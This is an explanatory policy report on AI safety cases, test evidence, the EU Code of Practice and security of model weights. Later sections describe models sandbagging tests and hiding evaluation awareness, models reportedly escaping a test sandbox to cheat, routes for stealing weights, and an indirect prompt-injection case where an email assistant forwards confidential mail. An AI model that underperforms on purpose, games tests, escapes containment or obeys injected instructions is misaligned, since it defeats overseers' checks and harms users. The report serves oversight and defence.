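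The same paper notes that a developer's safety case may be of little use to its customers. The reviewers of that case took severe harm to mean more than $1 billion in damage, but a bank that builds a product on the model would care about much smaller losses. Suppliers of car and railway components state the conditions under which a part is safe to use, and the paper recommends that frontier developers do the same for their models. Otherwise, each customer has to build its own safeguards and work out how to show they are sufficient.

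### Have AI safety cases drifted from safety practice?

Feakins and colleagues argue that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and update it until the system is retired. The AI versions focus on whether to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only part of the argument. In many AI safety cases, the argument is essentially that the developer tested the model and found nothing wrong.

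A fuller case would start before training. The developer might explain why it did or did not filter weapons-related material out of the training data. It would also keep a hazard log listing each known danger and who is responsible for dealing with it.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template behind the worked case. It supports its claim about novel attacks directly with evidence, such as monitoring records and emergency plans, without an argument linking the evidence to the claim. The argument is needed because a description of a monitoring system does not explain why the system would catch a new kind of attack in time.

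They then question the main reason for using safety cases. Supporters cite their use in nuclear power and aviation. If AI safety cases leave out the techniques those industries rely on, the industries' experience is no reason to expect the AI versions to work.

This criticism is largely right, though frontier AI developers cannot simply copy aviation. Engineers design an engine to a specification, whereas developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, as Lee and colleagues emphasise. A safety case for a model therefore has to rely more on testing than one for an engine. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of the quantitative methods from other industries to struggle with AI. Goemans and colleagues presented their template as a proof of concept and did not think a complete safety case for a frontier model was feasible in 2024.

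### Objections to the method

A company that wants to release a model has a reason to look for arguments that the model is safe and to stop looking once it finds one. Feakins and colleagues discuss a related objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That reply works only if the company starts the safety case before it has decided to release the model.

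Independent review is a stronger protection, provided that the reviewers can see the full case. Outside reviewers found defeaters in the safety case by Phuong and colleagues, which supports this. Some researchers have also proposed a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also explain that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence about whether they would be useful alongside safety cases.

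Safety engineers worry about "paper safety", their term for a case that a company writes to satisfy a procedure and then ignores. A long, well-organised document can also give false assurance to a reviewer who lacks the time or expertise to check it. The usual reply is that companies should update a safety case as the system and its use change. AI companies do not yet seem to do this. Bengio and colleagues cite research which found that even leading firms often have no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents. The people responsible for a safety case might therefore never learn of an incident that invalidates one of its claims.

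Unknown hazards are a more basic problem, because a developer cannot test for a danger it has not imagined. Goemans and colleagues say this uncertainty may be the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases. A developer can leave wide safety margins, monitor how people use the model, and withdraw it if something unexpected happens. These measures are much less useful once a company has published a model's weights, so the safety case for such a model needs to anticipate more hazards from the start.

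Even a complete list of hazards would not settle how much risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier developers' safety frameworks typically have no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit because they thought nobody could reliably measure a frontier model against one. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without an event to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that it happens less than once in ten million years. Any such figure would have to come from modelling and expert judgment.

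British safety regulation offers a way to judge safety without a fixed numerical limit on risk. Companies must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think the principle could help with AI. It works best when people can roughly compare costs and benefits, as when a nuclear plant decides whether to buy more protective equipment. It gives less guidance about a small chance of human extinction. If the harm is effectively infinite, no precaution is disproportionately expensive, and the company could never release the model. Someone still has to decide which risks society will accept, and a developer should not decide alone, because other people would bear much of the harm.

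### What Measure 7.2 of the EU Code requires

The EU has left much of that decision to developers but requires them to explain it. Under Measure 7.2 of the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025), a company that has signed the Code must justify in detail why its model's systemic risks are acceptable. The justification goes in the Model Report, the document on risks and mitigations that the company gives to the AI Office. The justification must include safety margins and the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. The company must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision.

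This is close to a safety case. In the worked example, the justification would be the argument from the test scores to the top claim. The safety margin would be the gap between the limit of 15 and the apprentices' score of 20, and one condition would be the arrival of a much better agent program.

*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires the safety margin to allow for improvements in the model after the assessment, tests that understate the model's capabilities, and safeguards that people get around. If the company cannot conclude that the risks are acceptable, it must not go ahead until it has taken measures to make them acceptable.

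Measure 7.6 of the Code also requires a company to update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been materially undermined. The Code's examples include one of the listed conditions coming true and a serious incident involving a similar model. In the worked case, the developer would have to update its report after learning that novices could solve 17 exercises, though the Code requires only that it do so within a reasonable time.

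Measure 7.2 is still less demanding than a full safety case. It does not require a company to link each claim to its evidence, so a few pages of general reasoning might look sufficient until the AI Office examined them closely. The failure conditions cover changes that would make a sound justification fail later, but not flaws that were there from the start, such as a badly chosen set of exercises. The safety margin may allow for some of these flaws, but Measure 7.2 does not require the company to list the strongest objections to its own argument.

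The companies also define what level of risk is acceptable. They must normally set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, and explain why using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both comply if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

### How far developers have adopted safety cases

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Measure 7.2. Meta is not on the list, so it must show that it complies with the AI Act in other ways.

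Outside the Code, most developers rely on safety frameworks, which are company-wide rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025. A framework applies to all of a company's frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. Buhl and colleagues explain that a developer can use a safety case to show that it followed its framework, but must also show that doing so makes the system safe enough. For example, xAI based its thresholds on scores in public tests of dangerous capabilities. A model that scores below a threshold complies with the framework, but in a safety case the developer would have to explain why that score is low enough.

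Bengio and colleagues found that the use of safety cases was limited and inconsistent, and that experts still disagreed about whether they suit general-purpose AI. Several leading developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, did refer to safety cases in their frameworks. Some used a safety case or a similar analysis to justify their choice of safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold. By February 2026, frameworks commonly called for either a safety case or an analysis of the risk remaining after safeguards were in place, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The choice matters because a company can list the remaining risks without arguing that they are acceptable.

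The quality of the resulting documents is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported on their practices under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme. Most combined test results with expert judgment, but few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their documented safeguards worked in practice.

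## Test results as evidence

The hacking case above relied on two low scores. A low score can mean that the model is harmless, but it can also mean that the testers tested it badly, that safeguards hid what it could do, or that it detected the test and performed below its ability.

### Four kinds of test

| Kind of test | What goes in | What testers score | What a reassuring result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
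| **Capability evaluation** | Questions or tasks, ideally with tools supplied and safeguards off | Share solved, compared with people's scores | The model could not do these tasks, given this much effort from the testers |
| **Propensity evaluation** | Scenarios that leave the model free to misbehave, such as a chance to deceive its user | How often it does so | The model seldom misbehaves in scenarios like these |
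| **Red-teaming** | Attacks that testers invent and adapt as they go | Failures found, and the effort each one took | These testers found nothing in the time they had |
| **Safeguard test** | Harmful requests, plain and disguised, with the filters on | Share that get through | The safeguards stop attacks of these kinds |

The result of a capability evaluation can depend on the task chosen. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two biology studies with different results. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage work. Anyone who had seen only the first study would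 probably have overestimated what a novice could do in the laboratory. But the second study doesn't prove safety either, because a trial of that size can miss a modest effect and models have improved since.

Propensity results depend heavily on the scenarios. A model might deceive no one in 500 customer-service conversations because deception would gain it nothing. To learn more, the testers would have to write scenarios in which deceiving the user helps the model finish its task.

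If red-teamers get a model to produce working malware and can repeat the result, they have proved that the model can do it. If they fail, the value of that evidence depends on how well their methods distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If the campaign would instead break 85% of safe models, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Companies usually report the attack success rate alone, which does not distinguish the two cases.

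A safeguard test is easiest to interpret alongside a capability evaluation of the same model, because a filter's failures matter little if the model can't help with a weapon.

### What Appendix 3 of the EU Code requires

Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice must complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model. Appendix 3 requires the model evaluations in that assessment to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Lighter tests during development, such as automated ones, need not meet this standard.

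Internal validity means that the result is accurate for the test itself. The Code's examples of how to show it include using large enough samples, keeping test questions out of the training data, and repeating the test under different conditions. A hacking score would lack internal validity if the model had seen the solutions during training.

External validity means the result is a reasonable proxy for how the model behaves outside the test. A company can support it by documenting how the test environment differs from the real one. For the hacking exercises, it might note that the targets had no security staff watching them.

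Reproducibility means that others can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. A company can show this through a successful repeat by an outside party, or by securely giving the AI Office enough of the data and code.

The appendix also covers elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers can give the model better tools, more computing time or better prompts, or train it further on the task. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. If the risk scenario involves a criminal group with skilled programmers, it is not enough for staff to type questions into a chat window. Testing must also match expected use, so a company that plans to sell the model as a coding agent must test it with an agent's tools.

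Evaluators need time and access to do this. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. This is a benchmark, not a fixed minimum, so a company could defend a shorter test of a familiar kind. Access must include, as appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Otherwise evaluators could mistake a refusal for inability, and the company would learn of the capability only when someone found a way around the refusal.

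Both the company's own staff and qualified outside evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, as long as the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

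The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators but fails to appoint any. The search must start early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and the company must allow for the extra uncertainty of having no outside test when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can test for bioweapons risk, so some exception is probably necessary. But the company runs the search itself, and the Code does not say how much uncertainty to add.

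Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must normally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers send a model 3,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. Let p be the true failure rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, statisticians conventionally set this chance at 5%:

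(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound because, if the true rate were any higher, n clean trials would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 10 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | About 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
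| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test cannot show that. For a target of one failure in a billion, testers would need about three billion runs without a failure, according to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026). Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of requests, while models in use handle billions a day.

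Such tests are good evidence about common failures but almost no evidence about rare ones. Kaur asks how far a clean result should move a regulator who starts out thinking a model is equally likely to fail at a given rate or at half that rate. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 clean trials should lower the regulator's estimate of the chance of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result should lower it only to about 44%.

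The frontier laws are mostly about rare failures. Kaur calculates that if the higher rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 clean trials could not halve its odds. For a risk that rare, the developer needs other evidence, such as proof that the model lacks the underlying knowledge, instead of a bigger benchmark.

Jones and colleagues used a small set of test requests to forecast a model's risk across a much larger set. They estimated how often each request would get past the model's refusals if sent repeatedly, rather than recording whether it did so once. Many requests that a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of getting through. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as the number of requests grew, which made extrapolation possible. With 900 requests, they forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of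 ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to be useful for planning, but a regulator could not rely on it to distinguish a risk of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers reword each of 100 requests 30 times, they have 3,000 trials. But if the model responds the same way to every rewording of a request, those trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Grading errors also weaken the bound. If an automatic grader misses half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles.

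For agents, the meaning of a test result depends on whether a trial is a single step or a whole task. An agent with a 0.1% chance of a serious error at each step has a 9.5% chance of making at least one in a 100-step task, if the errors are independent. A clean record also doesn't show how much damage an error would do. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies agents that take many steps, concludes that a clean record puts an upper bound on the risk of a whole campaign only when combined with a model of the losses from failures.

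### When the inputs are not random

Even with perfect grading and 3 million independent trials, the bound holds only for requests drawn at random from the same population as the test. Attackers instead try variations until one works, then use it repeatedly and often share it.

If one wording in a million gets past a model's filter, a test with 3,000 random wordings will almost certainly find no failures. But an attacker who finds that wording gets a harmful answer every time, and once it is on a public forum, the failure rate depends on how many people copy it. The test accurately measured the failure rate for random wordings, but that rate no longer matters when people are copying one that works.

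Attackers do find such inputs. Bengio and colleagues describe a study that invited the public to attack AI models with prompt injections, inputs written to get around a model's safeguards, and collected more than 60,000 successful attacks. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues do not solve this problem, because they assume that attackers do not adapt.

Honest users can also break the assumption. A company may test single questions in English and then sell a product that holds long conversations in 40 languages. Boeing's tanker data had the same weakness. Drawing test requests from a trial with real users helps, but people's habits and the tools connected to the model change after release.

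### Models that recognise tests

A test of behaviour also assumes that the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Developers usually check this by having another model search the tested model's written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation". A fall in such remarks is not reassuring, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) explains, citing figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned without being asked that it was being tested in 11.0% of cases, and the newer Opus 4.6 did so in only 2.3%. But when the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, the share identified correctly rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6.

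A developer that counted only spontaneous remarks would have thought the problem had shrunk by about four-fifths. The 45.5% figure is also an imperfect measurement, because the question may prompt the model to detect what it had missed before.

Researchers can also study a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training simple classifiers on this activity in six models. In every model, the classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones, with a score above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This does not settle whether the models believed they were being tested, since test prompts may just be written differently.

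To test whether such methods detect real recognition, Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test, and to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. The symbol let them check the methods' predictions. They tried ten classifiers and two other kinds of method that read internal activity, without giving any of them information about what the symbol meant. None could reliably predict when the symbol would appear.

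The experiment leaves a gap on safety tests, where regulators would most want an answer. The model added the symbol to 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, but to only 5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark. The HarmBench figure rose to 94.3% when the model's instructions said it was being evaluated. The finding therefore mostly concerns models recognising exam questions, which is an easier case than a model quietly recognising a safety test.

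It is also unclear how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Aranguri and Bloom in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. In another 2026 study, Knecht and colleagues added such remarks to the reasoning of open-weight models or removed them, and found small effects at most. Until this is settled, a good result on a test that the model could recognise is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it appears.

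### Models that underperform

The main worry in a capability evaluation is sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability. Anyone who wanted a dangerous model to pass could train it to do this. Sandbagging might also arise by accident, for example when a developer tries to remove a dangerous skill but only teaches the model to hide it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind trial by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI. The trial examined whether testers would notice models deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were honest but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the testers. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which models were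 underperforming.

The testers classified one model out of five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three others. Reading transcripts did not help much because the first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model, so the wrong answers looked like ordinary mistakes. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the testers classified two of the five correctly.

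Training did restore the sandbagging models' full performance after they saw a single correct answer to a question from the relevant test. Testers may therefore be able to measure what a model can do without knowing whether it was sandbagging. Examples from other tests did not work, so testers need at least one correct answer from the relevant test, which could be hard to obtain for a task that no expert has solved.

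The trial's sandbagging models all came from one base model, and it tested only ten models in total, including a practice round, so it gives no general detection rate. Password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags without being trained to. Even so, the trial strongly supports letting evaluators train the model. The Code lists further training as an elicitation technique, but an outside evaluator who can only send prompts cannot use it.

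Scores can also be too high. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

### What published results leave out

Outsiders can look for these problems only if the developer describes the test in enough detail, and most published results lack that detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of entries (one for each combination of model, benchmark and metric) lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so there was nothing to compare it with. Where several organisations had reported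 the same measure, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

Those figures cover benchmarks of every kind, from mathematics to safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts. The checklist includes, among other things, the number of questions, who or what graded the answers, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how human experts scored on the test, and what result would have proved the conclusion wrong.

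Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed of spring 2025. All three left the same seven of the 23 criteria unmet. No report gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion.

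Missing details can change what a reader concludes from a test result. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions in a format with one correct choice per question. The model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested no change. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, recommends a harder format in which the model has to pick out every correct choice. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores in the easier format had probably reached a ceiling, which hid a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

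The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts and found that Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

Other developers disclosed less. Meta's report on Llama 4 mentioned tests of whether the model could help with such weapons but gave no details of the methods, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

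### What a regulator could require

A regulator could start by asking the developer for a plan before the test begins. The plan would state the claim the developer wants to support, the number of independent trials, the score that would count as a failure and the result that would make the developer abandon the claim. Without a plan, the developer could choose the most favorable interpretation after seeing the results. The regulator could also use the plan to identify tests that are too small. For example, a test with 3,000 trials cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a million.

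The report on a finished test should identify the exact version of the model, which safeguards were on, what tools the model had and how much effort went into elicitation. It should show results with and without safeguards side by side. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), adds the evaluator's relationship with the developer and a margin of error for almost every score. In its example, a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly. The 95% range runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

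A regulator could ask what the testers did to rule out sandbagging and test recognition. For capability tests, the best available answer is that training the model on correct examples did not raise its score. For behavioural tests, the developer could report how often the model identified the test as a test, both when asked and unprompted.

The regulator also needs to see test inputs and outputs, because a summary cannot show that answers were graded wrongly. Under Measure 7.3 of the European Commission's Code, signatories must give the AI Office all relevant results, an account of how they ran and scored each test, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Five samples are enough to understand a test but too few to check its grading. If the grader had misjudged 20% of the answers, five random samples would miss every mistake about a third of the time. The AI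 Office can ask for more, and about 60 samples would give it a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 5% of answers, by the 3/n rule. An auditor who also had the code and settings could rerun part of the test.

Developers can fairly object to publishing everything, since a full set of bioweapons questions or successful attacks would help people who want to cause harm. ISED suggests different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and developers. McCaslin and colleagues propose that when a developer withholds something from the public, an independent body should see it and publish a statement in the developer's report.

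Some test questions should be kept secret, even from developers. Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, and a high score may then reflect memorised answers instead of ability. ISED recommends that impartial third parties hold back part of each test set and compare a model's scores on the public and secret parts. The secret part would have to be large, because a developer can use the published questions to generate thousands of similar ones for training.

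## Evidence that models and systems are secure

Safety tests describe a model that its developer still controls. If someone steals the weights, or tricks a deployed system into obeying hidden instructions, the results may no longer apply. Companies therefore need separate evidence of security, covering three things:

- **The model weights and training systems**, which a thief could copy or a saboteur could alter.
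- **The deployed product**, such as a chatbot or agent, which attackers can reach through its ordinary interface.
- **The organisation**, meaning its staff and contractors, and the accounts and buildings they can enter.

A weakness in any of these can undo good work on the others. For example, encrypting the weights does not protect them if an engineer who can decrypt them takes a bribe to leak them.

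### How a security claim is built

A claim that a model is secure is testable only if it specifies the attacker, because every system can resist some attackers and not others. The developer then chooses controls that should stop that attacker and has people try to get past them.

Suppose a developer claims that a criminal gang could not steal its two terabytes of model weights. One control is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. A thief could copy them in under six hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than six years at 10 kilobytes a second. The developer then hires testers to attempt the theft. If they find a forgotten copy on a researcher's workstation, the claim is false even though the limit on the servers works perfectly.

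*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways to steal model weights. These include finding forgotten copies, phishing, bribery, attacks on suppliers and armed break-ins. Some are cheap. A $180 USB cable, for example, gives an attacker full remote control of a device. Extra spending on one kind of defence does not make up for a gap in another, so evidence about encryption alone cannot support a broad claim that weights are protected from theft.

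The testers also need to resemble the attacker that the security claim covers. If a small firm fails to break in after two weeks, that is reasonable evidence that the system can resist an opportunistic hacker, but weak evidence that it can resist an intelligence agency that could spend years trying.

### What Commitment 6 of the EU Code requires

Signatories to the European Commission's Code of Practice must set a Security Goal that names the attackers they intend to stop. These must include insiders, outside attackers who do not work for a state, and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and may do later. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that it does not expect state hackers, although the Code does not name them.

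Appendix 4 of the Code lists security objectives and measures for achieving them. These are some of the main ones, with the records a regulator could use to check each.

| Objective | Measure in the Code | Evidence a regulator could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| **Account for every copy of the weights** | A secure register of all devices and locations that store them | A network scan compared with the register |
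| **Protect weights in storage and transit** | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, as appropriate | Records of who can use the keys |
| **Protect weights in use** | Confidential computing, as appropriate | Signed hardware records of the code that ran |
| **Restrict access** | Explicit authorisation of people and software, checked at least every six months | Access logs, including removals after staff changed jobs |
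| **Prevent copying through software** | Hardened interfaces, for example with limits on output | Results of staged attempts to extract the weights |
| **Reduce insider threats** | Background checks, training and periodic integrity tests | Test results and what the company did about failures |

The third row addresses a limit of encryption. A server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls the server at that moment may be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted data in a protected area of the hardware that the server's other software cannot read. But *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) identifies gaps in current chips. Memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not meant to resist physical attacks. Records from such a chip are therefore better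 evidence of protection against a remote hacker than against someone who can open the server.

The Code also treats the model as a possible insider threat that might copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage its training. Signatories must run models in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to contain them. OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging Face's systems, which is a reason to ask for proof that a sandbox works. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July 2026, days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible.

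A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective if it justifies the change in its Model Report. This flexibility is sensible because two companies may run very different data centres. The company must also use the report to describe its Security Goal and all its security measures, and to explain how the measures meet the goal.

The rules on outside review are weaker. The Code calls for independent security reviews if a company's "internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is the first to judge whether it is. A company with a large security team could decide that it needs no outside review, even though that team designed the defences. By contrast, the Code requires outside evaluators for safety tests unless an exception applies.

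The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that the public can already download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. But the Code gives no method for comparing two models when one is better at most tasks and the other is better at hacking. A regulator should ask for a comparison on dangerous capabilities, not only on general benchmarks.

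### RAND's security levels

Security Goals are easier to compare across companies if the companies describe attackers in the same way. RAND offers a scale of five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers that a system should be able to stop. For each level, it also lists benchmark measures that add to those of the levels below.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of the measures added |
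|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
| **SL2** | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Restricted software interfaces to the weights, red teams with access to designs and code |
| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on output, staged attempts to steal the weights |
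| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production use |

The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each of two independent layers, the chance of getting past both is one in 100. If the same administrator's password opens both, the chance is still one in ten. An assessor therefore has to look for shared weaknesses as well as count the layers.

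A developer that claims to have reached a security level should specify whether it has installed the benchmark measures or shown that it can stop the attackers. RAND warns that its benchmarks are not a complete standard. The experts it interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about basic controls, including whether output limits work and whether a company must restrict access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer.

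RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues, who belong to a task force that includes security staff from AI developers, published a first draft of an SL5 standard in March 2026. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029, which requires starting early on secure buildings and specialised chips. They have not settled whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

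### What developers say they meet

Developers seldom say which security level (SL) they have reached. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, and noted that nobody had said so publicly.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal's (2026) account of the story, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies "at or just below" level 3 (SL3), while Mehta's (2026) account, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, puts them below it. The difference matters because a company below SL3 may be vulnerable to criminal gangs and its own staff as well as to states. On either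 account, neither company could rely on its defences to stop skilled government hackers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had publicly committed to protecting their models' weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments. Some commitments are too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promised, once its models showed certain dangerous abilities, to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state actors "and eventually state-level actors". The developer gave no date for "eventually" and no measure of "extremely difficult", so it would be hard to show that it had broken the promise.

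The lack of known thefts of a developer's model weights is only weak evidence that they are secure. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights from any company, although RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked. A theft can go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, and government experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

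### The thinner duty in the state laws

The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois mainly require large developers to describe their security. Under the Illinois act, a large developer's safety framework must explain how the developer approaches "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

The clause does not require the developer to name an attacker, adopt any particular control or test the result. A developer could write that it encrypts its weights and limits access to staff who need it. In the EU, a signatory would also have to name the attackers it was trying to stop, list all its measures and explain why they were enough. The state clause also covers only weights, so a developer need not describe how it protects its products from hidden instructions.

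The state duty still has some force, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes and must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. But this rewards vague frameworks, since a promise to use "appropriate access controls" is much harder to break than a promise to check every access log weekly. Illinois will require an independent audit from 2028, but a vague framework will give the auditor little to check. The states could fix much of this by requiring each developer to name the attackers it aims to stop and report how it tested its defences against them.

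### Testing the deployed product

In a penetration test, a company hires people to break into its systems as a real attacker would, within agreed limits. They might try to log in as another customer or exploit outdated software. Their report describes each way in and how serious it is. The company then fixes the problems and asks for a retest. A useful report also lists the parts the testers were not allowed to touch, since the test results do not cover them.

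AI products also need tests for prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read, such as a web page or an email. Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads and sends email. Testers send it 200 invoices with hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address, and it follows them six times, a success rate of 3%. An attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰).

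Testers should also record what the assistant can do when an attack succeeds. If it can draft emails but needs the user's approval to send them, a successful injection does much less damage. Evidence about permissions is often stronger than an attack success rate because it does not depend on whether testers anticipated a real attacker's wording.

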